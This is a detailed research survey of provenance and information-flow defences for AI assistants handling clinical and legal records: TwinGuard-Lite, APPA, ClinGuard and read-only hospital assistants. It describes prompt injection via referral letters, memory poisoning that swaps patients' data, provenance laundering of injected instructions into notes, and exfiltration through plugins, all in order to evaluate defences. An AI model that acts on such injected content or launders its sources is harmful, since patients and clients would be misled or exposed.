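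The principle constrains disclosure but leaves endorsement unrestricted. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, show how an attacker can exploit this. In a sealed-bid auction, an auctioneer whom both bidders trust receives Alice's bid and then Bob's. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can submit the formula "Alice's bid plus one". The auctioneer's program computes the number and endorses it as Bob's bid, so Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. The label rules allow this because Bob's bid is marked as secret from both bidders, so it may contain Alice's secret. If the label had let Bob read his own bid, the rules would have stopped Alice's number from flowing into it.

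Their remedy, transparent endorsement, forbids endorsing information that its provider could not have seen. With reader lists, this means the provider must be a permitted reader of the endorsed value. The researchers call the combination of transparent endorsement and robust declassification nonmalleable information flow.

AI assistants make this trick easier because they fill in blanks from whatever they have read. Suppose an opponent's letter offers to settle "for the highest amount your client has approved". The assistant finds the amount in the client's confidential file and reports an offer of $480,000. If the lawyer endorses that figure as the opponent's offer and the assistant confirms it in a reply, the opponent learns the client's limit. Transparent endorsement would block the lawyer's endorsement, since the opponent couldn't have known the number.

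Something similar can happen in medicine even without an attacker. An outside letter might state "allergies as in your records", and the assistant might then take a penicillin allergy from the local chart and list it in its digest as reported by the outside hospital. The doctor would see two sources that agree, although the allergy information in both came from the local chart.

In a paper of November 2026, Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, define the property by comparing two attackers. The real attacker can build a submission out of secrets it can't read, as Bob did. The ideal attacker can't. A program $p$ is secure if, for every real attacker, some ideal attacker produces the same behaviour, including what the attacker learns:

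$$\forall A_{\text{real}}\ \exists A_{\text{ideal}}:\quad [\![\,p \mid A_{\text{real}}\,]\!] \approx [\![\,p \mid A_{\text{ideal}}\,]\!]$$

They also gave machine-checked proofs that, for programs passing their label checks, it is enough to consider what an attacker can do at the points where the program endorses or declassifies something. This supports concentrating audits on the log of endorsements and disclosures. The proofs cover a simple programming language with no language model in it, so the guarantee does not extend to an institution that adopts the method for its AI assistant.

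### Endorsement by an approved check

A program can also do the endorsing, as in Askarov and Myers's embargo example. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI assistants. When APPA blocks an action, it lists the institution's pre-registered ways to make that action permissible.

One option is a ruling on that single action by a person, a fixed rule or another model, within limits set by the institution. This ruling is an approval, because it applies to the exact text of the action, works once and changes no labels. Another option is a registered sanitizer, a program that produces a cleaned replacement for the data, for instance with personal details removed.

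The assistant can also open a side conversation to read an untrusted document. Before opening it, the assistant sets the form of the answer, which may contain yes/no values, numbers within a range or choices from a closed list, but no free text. A validator checks the answer against that form, and APPA discards the rest of the side conversation.

For the heart clinic's letter, the form might have fields for a drug from the hospital's list, an action (start, stop, raise or lower) and a dose within the permitted range. The validator can certify that the answer contains no command and no impossible dose, but not that the heart clinic recommended the change or that the patient needs it. An answer to start the second blood thinner at a normal dose would pass. Kravchenko and colleagues state this limit, and in APPA a value that has passed the format check remains untrusted unless the institution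 has explicitly decided to trust it.

No attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs with APPA's protections on, and the assistant completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of a set of simulated office tasks, but only 35.0% when the researchers removed the listed remedies and 56.5% when they removed the side conversations. They tested three models on 44 task designs. They leave approval fatigue to future work, so it remains unclear how reliable human rulings would be.

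Some designs avoid endorsement by making trust depend only on the source. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes an assistant that compiles bibliographies. It can add an entry to the file only if the entry has the type "Trusted", and only the function that fetches records from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, can create entries of that type. The assistant can sort and select entries but can't create its own. The software checks each program before running it and rejects any that would do so.

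A clinic could give this status to test results that arrive directly from a laboratory. The software would then use the discharge summary only to decide which result to request, and nobody would have to endorse the summary. But the summary could point to the wrong result, such as a genuine negative skin test from another patient, so the software would also have to check that the result belongs to the right patient.

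## TwinGuard-Lite: checking updates before they enter a patient's record

Fides and Prudentia check what an assistant does while it works on a task. A false statement can do more lasting damage if the assistant saves it in the patient's record, where doctors and other assistants will read it months later. *TWINGUARD-LITE* (Chu and Islam, 2026) describes an October 2026 prototype that checks each update before it enters the record. Chu and Islam designed it for patient digital twins, software replicas of individual patients that keep information between sessions. Most such twins are still research projects, but the same checks would suit an ordinary chart that an AI assistant can write to.

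### Source zones and checks

In TwinGuard-Lite, no input changes the record directly. Each one first becomes a proposed update, which states the kind of event (such as a new medication), the patient, the hospital admission, the time, the value and the source. Sources fall into three zones:

| Zone | What it contains | May it change the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative patient evidence | Data from authenticated clinical sources, which may still be wrong | Yes |
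| Curated knowledge | Reference material, including the document store that the assistant searches | No, because it says nothing about this patient |
| Untrusted context | Free text, unvetted outside documents and anything a model wrote | No |

The gateway then applies three checks:

- **Source label.** It rejects a medication, diagnosis or laboratory result unless the update's label says "authoritative".
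- **Contradiction.** It rejects a medication that conflicts with one already stored for the same hospital admission. The list of conflicts has only two pairs, amiodarone with digoxin (both heart drugs) and warfarin with apixaban (both blood thinners).
- **Correct patient.** It compares the patient named in the update with the patient whose data stream the update came from, and rejects a mismatch.

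An update must pass every check. Chu and Islam decided against a combined score because strong evidence on one point could make up for a failure on another. For example, a laboratory result with a flawless source could end up in the wrong person's chart. The gateway logs each decision and the rule behind it. The design follows Clark and Wilson's principle that a procedure must either validate outside data or reject it.

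In the penicillin case, the gateway would reject the skin test result because the outside discharge summary is an unvetted document. It would accept the same result if the outside hospital sent it over a connection that the clinic labels authoritative. Neither decision would depend on whether the result is true. The prototype has no step for a doctor to check the original test and endorse the result.

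Chu and Islam also define rules for how a record may change over time and for which actions a stored fact may trigger, but they haven't implemented either set.

### What the test measured

The test used 500 intensive-care stays by 362 people, taken from a public research database. Chu and Islam divided these people at random into a calibration group and a test group, and repeated this 20 times. Each run had about 29,000 proposed updates. About 28,000 were genuine, and the other 1,090 were software-generated attacks.

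Some attacks imitated injected text, which could be an obvious command, a plain false fact, or a fact with a forged "authoritative" label. Others imitated poisoned entries from the document store, and the rest were real values copied from another patient.

In the table, precision is the share of rejected updates that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the defence rejected.

| Defence | Precision | Recall | Genuine updates rejected per run |
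|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 100% | 15.8% | 0 |
| Anomaly detector | 16.0% | 23.6% | 1,386 |
| Source label only | 100% | 59.9% | 0 |
| Contradiction only | 76.4% | 2.8% | 9.4 |
| Correct patient only | 100% | 30.0% | 0 |
| Source label and contradiction | 98.6% | 60.5% | 9.4 |
| All three checks | 99.1% | 90.5% | 9.4 |

The keyword filter looked for the command words that the attack software used, so it caught every obvious command and nothing else. The anomaly detector flagged text with unusual character sequences. It caught 84% of the obvious commands but only 4% of the values copied from other patients, because those values were genuine hospital data.

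Without the patient check, recall falls from 90.5% to 60.5%. Chu and Islam didn't test the other two pairs of checks, but the patient check and the other two caught almost entirely different attacks, so we can estimate the results for those pairs. Recall would probably drop to about a third without the source label check. Without the contradiction check, it would stay near 90%, and the gateway would reject no genuine updates.

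These figures look strong partly because of how the researchers built the test. Most of the attacks carried an accurate label such as "untrusted", and the source label check rejects those by definition. The check also ignores treatments, which make up 12% of the events in the dataset.

Chu and Islam's software sent the attacks straight to the gateway, without using a language model, assistant or document search. The test therefore can't show how often a forged letter would lead an assistant to propose a false update, or what that update would look like. Chu and Islam consider an experiment with a working assistant the most important next step.

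### When the source label is false

Every attack that passed all three checks carried a forged "authoritative" label. To see how much the gateway relied on this label, Chu and Islam repeated the test with the document store falsely marking its poisoned entries as authoritative. The gateway then admitted 92.9% of them, and its overall recall fell to 62.6%.

Only the contradiction check could still stop these entries, and it rarely applied. Across all 20 runs of the main test, attackers forged the label on 2,211 updates. They could aim only 171 of these at a patient already taking a drug from a listed pair. The check caught 84% of those 171, or 6.5% of all the forgeries.

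A hospital could produce the same failure without any attacker by labelling everything in its own chart authoritative, including scanned outside summaries.

A clinic can fix this by taking the label from something the sender can't simply type in, such as an authenticated connection or a digitally signed message that names the patient. TwinGuard-Lite doesn't do this. Its patient check stopped every attack that copied data between patients, but only because the test supplied the true origin of each update. A clinic would have to establish that origin itself. A network for exchanging records could help by confirming which organisation sent a message, but it wouldn't confirm that the message names the right patient.

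The patient check also examines only direct updates to a record. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested an assistant that answers questions about hospital records and keeps one memory for all its users. Posing as an ordinary user, they planted false notes in that memory that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number. With GPT-4o-mini and no other entries in memory, the assistant later used the wrong patient's data in 62% of attempts. The rate fell to 6.7% when the memory already held six legitimate entries.

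The experiment used a single pair of patients and small, older models, so rates in a real hospital could be quite different. Still, the planted note changes nobody's record, so a check on record updates would not examine it, and the shared memory needs its own check.

### False alarms on one drug pair

Over the 20 runs, the full gateway wrongly rejected 187 genuine updates. That is 0.033% of all genuine updates, but the contradiction check caused every one of these rejections, and most updates have nothing to do with the drugs on its list. The rate rises as the count narrows to the updates that the check can affect:

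| Genuine updates counted | Number per run | Share wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28,041 | 0.033% |
| Medications | 2,997 | 0.31% |
| Those naming any of the four listed drugs | 66 | 14.2% |
| Those naming amiodarone or digoxin | 28.5 | 32.8% |

The 0.033% figure measures how much extra work the gateway would create for a hospital, about nine cases in 28,000 updates. The 32.8% figure matters more to a doctor whose patient takes one of these two drugs. It is also the better guide to the effect of a longer list of conflicts, since each new pair could add false alarms.

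All 187 rejections came from eight people who received both drugs, and the same people appeared in several runs. Some of these prescriptions may have been deliberate, because doctors do combine the two drugs with a lower dose of digoxin. The data also left out the dates when patients stopped taking a drug, so some patients may never have taken both at once. Warfarin with apixaban never triggered the check, because apixaban doesn't appear in the data. The contradiction check stopped 144 attacks that the other checks would have missed, but it rejected a larger number of genuine updates.

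The 99.1% precision also depends on how common attacks are. If $\pi$ is the share of updates that are attacks, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Attacks made up 3.7% of updates in the test. If only one update in 10,000 were an attack, precision would be about 21%, so roughly four out of five rejected updates would be genuine.

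The contradiction check always rejects whichever drug arrives later, even if the earlier entry is the false one. If a clinic extended the check to allergies, a penicillin allergy already in the chart would block a genuine skin test result that contradicts it, as well as a forged one. Chu and Islam recommend holding flagged updates for a clinician, along with the rule that flagged them, instead of silently rejecting them. The clinician could then reconcile the conflicting entries.

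### Laundering through summaries and tools

A label can also become false without anyone forging it. Many assistants condense what they have read into short notes for later sessions, and these notes can omit the source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page containing an instruction to resume a certain workflow. The assistant records it in its notes as "user workflow memory", as if the user had set it up.

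Six small open models were asked to write helpful notes but were not told to track sources. On tasks from AgentDojo, 95.8% to 100% of the notes presented outside content as the user's history or as an established procedure. Larger current models may do better. A filter for injected commands would find little in such notes, because the rewriting often removes the command's original wording.

TwinGuard-Lite applies Denning's rule to each claim in a note rather than to the whole note, with an exception when the software has recorded a specific permission from the user. The software stores the labels outside the text, so including the words "confirmed by the user" in a note does not raise its trust level. Labelling each claim separately also avoids a problem with Fides, in which one untrusted document lowers the label of a whole conversation.

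Another solution is not to store the model's interpretations. *PIA* (2026) describes a deployed health assistant that saves test values as the source stated them, with the quotation, the type of source and the dates, and writes a new interpretation each time someone asks. It stores a test result only if the test's name exactly matches an entry in a medical dictionary. This keeps out garbled names, but a false skin test result with a correct name would pass.

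TwinGuard-Lite puts everything a model writes in the untrusted zone, so a summary correctly labelled as model-written can't enter the record. Trusted tools are a bigger problem, because a hospital's medication service might be properly authenticated and still pass on a list that a stranger uploaded.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, measured what happens in this situation. Singh's memory system stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, for example 90% for "allergic to penicillin" and 10% for "not allergic". Each new claim shifts these probabilities according to the reliability $r$ of its source. With two possible values, the odds of the claimed value change as follows:

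$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

The software sets $r$ to the channel's trust level or a score for how confident the wording sounds, whichever is lower. The score alone would be easy to exploit, since false claims that Singh wrote in a confident style scored 0.96 on average, against 0.25 for hedged ones. Confident wording therefore can't raise $r$ above the channel's trust level.

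In a simulation, an attacker repeated a false value up to 50 times against four trusted statements of the true one. The attacker's channel had a trust level of 0.2, so with two possible values, each repetition divided the odds of the false value by four. The attack never succeeded against TwinGuard-Lite in 400 trials. It always succeeded against a memory that kept the newest value. When the attacker made ten or more false claims, it also always succeeded against a memory that kept the most frequent value.

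Singh then sent the same false claims through a tool that the assistant trusted. The attack succeeded every time when the claims took on the tool's trust level, and failed every time when the simulation gave them the trust level of their original source. So a channel's trust level protects the record only if the software can trace data back through every tool. Singh assigned the levels by hand and simulated this tracing, which is the hard part to build.

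The defence also blocked true corrections. When a reliable source sent its corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, accuracy on a set of conflicting statements fell from 100% to 54%. At $r = 0.3$, the formula multiplies the odds of a claim by about 0.43, so a letter saying that the patient is not allergic raises the estimated probability of the allergy. That makes sense for a source that usually lies, but not for a hospital whose letters the clinic hasn't verified. Setting $r$ to 0.5 would leave the odds unchanged until someone checked the letter, and Singh found that the protection against repeated claims still held at that level.

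Karunanidhi, whose ranking rule similarly shut out true evidence, suggests reserving a limited share of the retrieved material for untrusted entries instead of lowering their scores. Nobody has built this yet. A clinic could similarly show the outside result, with its source, beside the local allergy entry and change the entry only after a doctor endorses the result.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* tested laundering on eight larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The attacks used rewritten notes, trusted tools that repeated the attacker's content, and several planted items that appeared to confirm one another. They succeeded in 68% of runs against a defence that scored how trustworthy the text looked, and in 47% against one that traced how each note was created.

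The attacks also succeeded in 68% of runs against a defence modelled on Fides and CaMeL, because the defence checks one session at a time and assumes that stored memory is clean. They never succeeded when the software set each item's label from an authenticated channel as it stored the item, then passed that label on to everything derived from it. Like TwinGuard-Lite, this method fails if the channel gives the wrong source for its data.

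### Recording each decision

Since labels will sometimes be wrong, a hospital must be able to find out later which updates it accepted and why. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a software layer that checks the actions an AI assistant plans to take and records every decision. Its worked example is arranging a patient's move from hospital to a nursing facility, but a clinic could check and log updates to a patient's record the same way.

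For each decision, the log keeps the data the software had at that moment, the evidence, the rules with their version numbers, the options it rejected and the people who had to sign. Each entry also contains a hash, a short code computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash:

$$h_n = H(\text{entry}_n,\ h_{n-1})$$

If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches and the chain breaks from that point on. The software also signs each entry to show which component wrote it. An administrator with enough access could still delete the newest entries or replace the whole log along with the program that verifies it. Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to send the latest hash regularly to an outside party, store the log on media that nobody can overwrite, and keep a separate copy for its oversight staff.

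The log can't correct a false label. If the document store marked a poisoned entry as authoritative, the log would keep that mark. But once staff discovered the problem, they could use the log to list every update from that source and find the decisions that relied on them.

ClinGuard's versioned rules could have helped with the false alarms in TwinGuard-Lite. Every rule in ClinGuard has a named owner, who must supply cases the rule has to catch, cases it has to let through, and cases in which it should reach no verdict. A patient who takes amiodarone with a reduced dose of digoxin would be an obvious case to let through, and the simple pair rule would have failed that test before it was used on any real chart. Staff also have to rerun stored cases after each change to a rule. They review any action that the new version blocks, and a named person must approve any that it newly allows.

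So far, Wu and colleagues have tested only the software. Checking a log of 100,000 entries took 656 milliseconds. When they inserted 1,000 faults into proposals for invented patients, the checks caught 91.1%, but the researchers had derived the faults from the checks. In another set of 674 test transactions, the software approved none, partly because the data lacked forms that the rules require. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the software would handle legitimate work. A trial at Duke University's hospitals is planned. Three of the five authors have applied for a patent on the method.

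Running such a system would also take continuing work. Someone has to review each rule and retire it when practice changes, or the software will enforce outdated policy. ClinGuard authorises nothing when it can't write to its log, so a hospital would need a manual procedure for outages. Unclear cases go to a person, and too many of them would bring back the approval fatigue that Prudentia is meant to avoid.

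## Hospital assistants that may read the record but not act on it

TwinGuard-Lite and ClinGuard are still prototypes, but some hospitals already use a simpler safeguard. Their AI assistants can read a patient's record and answer questions about it, but they can't change the record or place orders. A clinician reads the answer and decides what to do. Stanford and Duke have each built such an assistant, and in September 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT to hospital records in a similar way.

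### What the three assistants read

Stanford's ChatEHR runs inside the hospital's record software. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026), a paper by its developers, explains that a clinician chooses the data sources and a time range, then asks questions. ChatEHR can load years of notes, test results and orders, as well as records from other hospitals that arrive through a health information exchange, a network for sharing patient records. More than half of the sessions used these outside records.

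Read-only assistants can be valuable. In one case, almost 70 stains of a lymph node sample had failed to identify a patient's cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis in a record from an outside hospital. Stanford's doctors treated it as a lead and checked it by showing the sample to specialists in skin pathology, who reached a definite diagnosis.

Stanford instructs the model to answer only from the notes it receives, without adding outside knowledge. This should reduce invented facts but could make false ones in the notes harder to catch. The four-step check by Sakib and colleagues works because a model can use its medical knowledge to reject a planted claim, which Stanford's instructions discourage. The instructions also call all the material "patient notes", whoever wrote it.

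Duke's Scout searches notes, test results, medication orders and allergy entries, and clinicians can upload outside documents such as PDFs. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, reports that each claim in an answer links to its source. For notes, the link leads to an "evidence card" showing the relevant passage.

OpenAI's plugin connects ChatGPT to Epic, a widely used hospital record software. Each clinician signs in with their own Epic account, and ChatGPT can read only what that clinician may see. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* states that the connection can't update records, place orders or message patients.

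| | ChatEHR | Scout | ChatGPT connected to Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Notes, results, orders, records from other hospitals | Notes, results, orders, allergies, uploaded documents | Notes, medications, conditions, visits, results |
| Writes or places orders | The paper describes no such function | The paper describes no such function | No |
| Shows where a statement came from | Not yet; Stanford plans automatic citations | Link for each claim | Points back to supporting chart information |
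| Who checks the answer | The user, after a training video that stresses checking | The user, with the evidence cards | The clinician, who should review the source record |
| Treats outside documents differently | Users can leave them out; otherwise no difference described | No difference described | OpenAI doesn't mention them |

None of the three developers describes a lower trust level for outside documents. Scout could probably add one fairly easily, because its software already keeps an identifier for each item it retrieves. Scout could then mark every claim that came from an uploaded file.

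ChatEHR's menu allows a cruder method, in which a doctor could ask the same question with and without the outside records and compare the answers. If the penicillin allergy disappears from the answer only when the outside records are included, the doctor knows to check those records. This comparison fails when staff have already copied the outside statement into a local note.

### How the developers tested them

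Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. In under three months, 1,075 trained users ran about 23,000 sessions. To estimate the error rate, the developers took a 10% sample of conversations and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare 719 summaries with the patients' records. The summaries contained an average of 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half had one unsupported claim or none.

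The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower. Duke used the same prompts with a different judge model, GPT-4.1, and checked some of its verdicts by hand. In five Scout outputs, the judge had flagged 17 claims as unsupported, but the record supported 11 of them. If Stanford's judge were wrong equally often, the average would fall from 2.33 to about 0.8 per summary, but five outputs are too few for a firm correction.

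Both hospitals measured whether the assistant's answer matched the record, not whether the record was true. If an outside letter contains a false skin test result and the assistant repeats it accurately, this method counts the claim as supported. NYU Langone, another hospital system, requires AI-drafted summaries to be "complete, concise, cohesive and confabulation free", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. A faithful summary of a forged letter could also meet all four requirements.

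Duke also ran a randomised trial with 20 staff members in seven specialties. Each completed a form for each of ten patients, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record software alone. For example, cancer staff prepared cases for a meeting on treatment. Senior physicians then scored the forms from 0 to 10 without knowing which had been completed with Scout.

| Measure | Record software alone | With Scout |
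|---|---|---|
| Typical time per patient (geometric mean) | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Perceived workload, 0–100 | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Accuracy, 0–10 | 8.08 | 8.28 |
| Completeness, 0–10 | 7.39 | 8.23 |
| Relevance, 0–10 | 8.50 | 8.55 |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept Scout if its quality scores were less than half a point worse, allowing for statistical uncertainty. It met that standard on all three scores, and the forms were clearly more complete. This is good evidence that such a tool saves time on genuine records. The researchers planted no errors, so the study provides little evidence about false records. Participants were also told to verify their work, and someone using the tool on a busy ward may check less.

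OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians gave 4,363 ratings across 27 uses and that 99.1% of them were "safe", which leaves about 39 that were not. OpenAI doesn't define "safe" in the announcement or state whether any of the test records contained false information.

### The comparison attributed to Mayo Clinic

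Heymann (2026), of the market-research firm Galen Growth, compares OpenAI's figure with an average error rate of about 26%, which Heymann wrongly describes as a Mayo Clinic finding about AI chart summaries. The study, *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in a Mayo Clinic journal, but the researchers work at Oregon Health & Science University and MedStar Health. It tested five "scribes", which listen to a visit and write the doctor's note, rather than products that summarise charts.

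The researchers played recordings of 14 simulated visits to each product and compared the resulting notes with a list of key facts. On average, the notes left out or garbled 26.3% of the facts, and about three-quarters of these errors were omissions. A free product did much worse than the rest, at 46.1%, and without it the average would be about 21%. Two products omitted a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

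Mayo Clinic has a tool for outside records called Record Time. Many Mayo patients come for a third or fourth opinion and bring unsorted documents from other hospitals, which the tool puts in order and summarises. One Mayo doctor told CNN that it saves between five and 30 minutes per visit (Duffy, 2026, *One of the world’s most prominent hospitals is testing how AI can revolutionize health care*). The article gives no error rate, which would be useful because nearly everything the tool reads comes from outside Mayo.

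Better evidence on written summaries comes from the University of California, San Francisco. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examines GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. GPT-4 left out relevant information in 47% of them and invented something in 42%, though most of the errors had little potential for harm. GPT-4 is now an old model. In a more recent study at Stony Brook University, physicians preferred AI-written discharge summaries to human ones for 95% of 60 hospital stays, but found errors in both kinds (UA.News, *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*).

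If hospitals adopt such tools widely, many of the outside summaries that reach a clinic will be AI drafts, which the clinic's own assistant will then summarise again. HIT Consultant (2026), discussing Mount Sinai's work on planted false recommendations, warns that an assistant could amplify an earlier AI's mistake in this way.

Results for one tool may also become outdated quickly. Stanford used another assistant, MedAgentBrief, to draft summaries of hospital stays and kept it in routine use for six months after the pilot ended. Stanford Medicine (2026) reports that Stanford switched the tool off in April 2026 because its record-software supplier was about to introduce a similar one. The researchers now plan to develop a way to evaluate vendors' tools.

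### What read-only access prevents

Read-only access is a strong defence against some attacks. If a referral letter contains a hidden instruction to order a drug or alter the patient's record, the assistant can't carry it out. In the penicillin case, the allergy would stay in the clinic's chart whatever the assistant concluded, so ordering software that compares prescriptions with the allergy list would still warn the doctor about amoxicillin.

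But the false skin test can still affect the patient through the doctor. Suppose the doctor asks about allergies, and the assistant replies that a skin test has ruled out the penicillin allergy. The doctor overrides the warning and orders amoxicillin. The hospital's software receives an order from an authorised doctor, with nothing to connect it to an outside letter. This is a release because untrusted data has influenced a consequential action, even though nobody has endorsed the letter. If the assistant's answer doesn't name its source, the doctor may not know that the letter exists.

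Fides would at least stop an assistant that tried to place this order itself, because its software tracks what the assistant has read, but nothing does this for the doctor. Read-only access therefore works well as a release rule only if the doctor checks the statement, and it doesn't help the doctor decide which statements need checking. A simple improvement would be to show outside claims separately and require the doctor to open the original before relying on such a claim to override an allergy warning.

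Some of Stanford's uses involve even less human review. ChatEHR also runs seven automated tasks, such as searching for patients who might qualify for hospice care or a transfer to a less intensive unit. Staff review the patients it flags, but the transfer task saves them from reviewing about 120 charts a day, so presumably nobody looks closely at many of the patients it passes over. If a false statement in an outside record made a patient look unsuitable, the assistant would affect that patient's care without changing the record or giving a clinician anything to check.

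A read-only connection also doesn't make the whole assistant read-only. OpenAI offers plugins for Slack, Google Drive and other business software in the same workspace as the Epic connection. It doesn't specify in its announcement which of these can send or save data while a chart is open. If one can, a hidden instruction in a referral letter could lead the assistant to send the chart to an outsider without changing the Epic record. A hospital should check every tool available in the conversation and, once the assistant has read a chart, disable those that can send data outside.

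An assistant with no other tools still has to display its answer. In the attack on Vincent AI, displaying the answer was enough to load an attacker's website. The rules for links, images and code in a law office's assistant also apply to a hospital's.

Read-only access may also be temporary. OpenAI describes its connection as "currently read-only". Heymann calls this the main limit on the product's usefulness and reports that competing tools from Epic, Abridge and Ambience can already act on what they find. Heymann's judgment is commercial and based on vendors' own descriptions, but it reflects real pressure on hospitals to let assistants do more than read. A hospital that relies on read-only access should decide on its rules for untrusted records before a software update adds the ability to write.

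### What a citation lets a doctor check

A citation lets the doctor quickly compare a statement with its source. If Scout reports a negative skin test, the doctor can open the evidence card and see whether the letter contains that result. This catches invented claims and misread numbers. If the card clearly identifies the document, the doctor can also see that a statement came from an uploaded file.

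A citation doesn't show whether the outside letter is right. The doctor could open the citation card, find a false sentence exactly as quoted and feel more confident in it. Two citations can also lead to the same mistake, for instance when a local note repeats the letter.

Citations also do little to help a doctor spot outdated information. When Duke's staff checked Scout's answers by hand, some of the errors they found were claims based on old notes that newer ones contradicted. The cited notes did contain those claims, so a doctor would also need to look for later notes to catch the errors.

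If the assistant leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor has no citation to check. Anderson and colleagues point out that correcting an omission requires the clinician to notice and remember what is missing. That is hard after a visit the clinician attended, and harder for a record they have never read. However, Scout's users produced more complete forms than people searching by hand, so a careful user with a good assistant may miss less than one without it.

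The evidence cards may not reveal hidden text either. Gao and colleagues don't say whether Scout shows a passage from an uploaded PDF as extracted text or as an image of the page.

How often do clinicians open the sources? Neither Stanford nor Duke reports a count. Shah and colleagues warn that users may check less as they get used to AI-written answers, and recommend tracking how often they view source documents. Duke's figures allow a rough estimate of how much checking is feasible. The five outputs that its staff reviewed contained 187 claims, or about 37 each:

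$$37 \text{ claims} \times 10 \text{ seconds} \approx 6 \text{ minutes}$$

The ten seconds are only an assumption, and a slower reader would need longer.

 

Participants in the trial spent about six minutes on the task, including typing the request and waiting for the answer. They probably opened only some of the cards. The five outputs had more flagged claims than average, so they may have been longer than usual.

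Evidence from similar tools suggests that people often miss errors when they review machine-written text. Anderson and colleagues cite research that found errors in 4.8% to 71% of notes clinicians had signed after using automatic dictation. They also cite a simulation in which clinicians often missed relevant errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. A hospital could get better figures for its own assistant by logging which citations users open and comparing the rates for outside documents and local notes.

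### Assistants that nobody approved

These safeguards apply only to software that the hospital controls, but a doctor can also paste an outside letter into a personal chatbot account. That chatbot has no access to the allergy list unless the doctor pastes that in too, and the hospital has no log of the question or the answer. If the doctor then copies the answer into a note, the false skin test enters the record as the doctor's own statement. Any label on the letter is lost, so an approved assistant that later reads the note will treat it as local evidence.

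*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 72% of whom said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. The figure doesn't show how many staff use unapproved tools or how often. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, a security company that benefits from concern about the problem.

An unapproved tool can also act without anyone asking it to. In 2024, an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. A read-only rule for the record system would not have prevented this, because the assistant never opened a record.

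Banning such tools is easier if staff have a convenient alternative. Stanford's first approved assistant, SecureGPT, was a separate website, and users had to copy text from the chart by hand. Stanford found that this limited its use and built ChatEHR into the record software instead. This should also make staff less tempted to use personal accounts, although Stanford hasn't measured this. Hospitals can also ask staff to mark any AI-written text they paste into a note and name its source document, so the next reader can trace the claim.

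## Outside hospital records: clinician review and the Health Gorilla lawsuit

Stanford's ChatEHR reads outside records that arrive over electronic exchange networks. A clinician reconciling such a record with the local chart can judge it properly only if its source is visible and genuine. In January 2026, the record-software company Epic filed a lawsuit alleging that sham healthcare providers had been using these networks.

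### How a record travels between hospitals

Two national frameworks set most of the rules for this exchange in the United States. Private organisations created Carequality, and Congress created the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), which the federal government operates (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, *Transfer Order*, 2026). More than 100,000 healthcare sites share data through TEFCA, and they have exchanged over 1.5 billion documents since it went live in December 2023 (TechTarget, *Epic touts interoperability wins*).

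In the penicillin case, the clinic could fetch the discharge summary like this:

1. A company called an implementer connects the clinic to a framework. Contracts bind both of them to the framework's rules.
2. The clinic's software asks for the patient's records. It supplies basic details about the patient and states a purpose, here treatment.
3. The other hospital's software finds the matching patient and sends the summary.

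According to Bloomberg Law's *Health Gorilla Failed to Protect Data From Bad Actors, Suit Says*, the complaint in the Epic case describes this exchange as happening in real time, using basic demographic information. So the hospital that answers a request usually has no direct relationship with the clinic that sent it. The hospital relies on the implementer, which has a duty to vet the organisations it connects, and the clinic relies on the same vetting when it accepts a document. If a sham clinic gets through, its documents look like any other clinic's, which launders untrusted records on a national scale. Under Denning's rule, each document would be only as trusted as the least trusted of its author, its sender and the implementer that vouched for the sender.

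### Reconciliation step by step

Federal rules for certifying medical record software set out what the software must let a clinician do with an incoming summary. The criterion is section 170.315(b)(2) in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers three lists, namely medications, allergies and intolerances, and problems (the patient's diagnoses). After matching the summary to the correct patient, the software must do the following for each list:

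1. Show the data from at least two sources in a single view, with the source and the date of the last change for every item.
2. Let the user build one reconciled list.
3. Let the user review the final list and confirm that it is accurate.
4. Update the chart once the user confirms.

This is endorsement at the level of single entries, which is much narrower than Prudentia's endorsement of a whole letter.

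For the penicillin case, the screen might look like this:

| Allergy | This clinic's list | List in the discharge summary |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | Hives, last changed March 2019 | No entry |
| Latex | No entry | Rash, last changed October 2026 |

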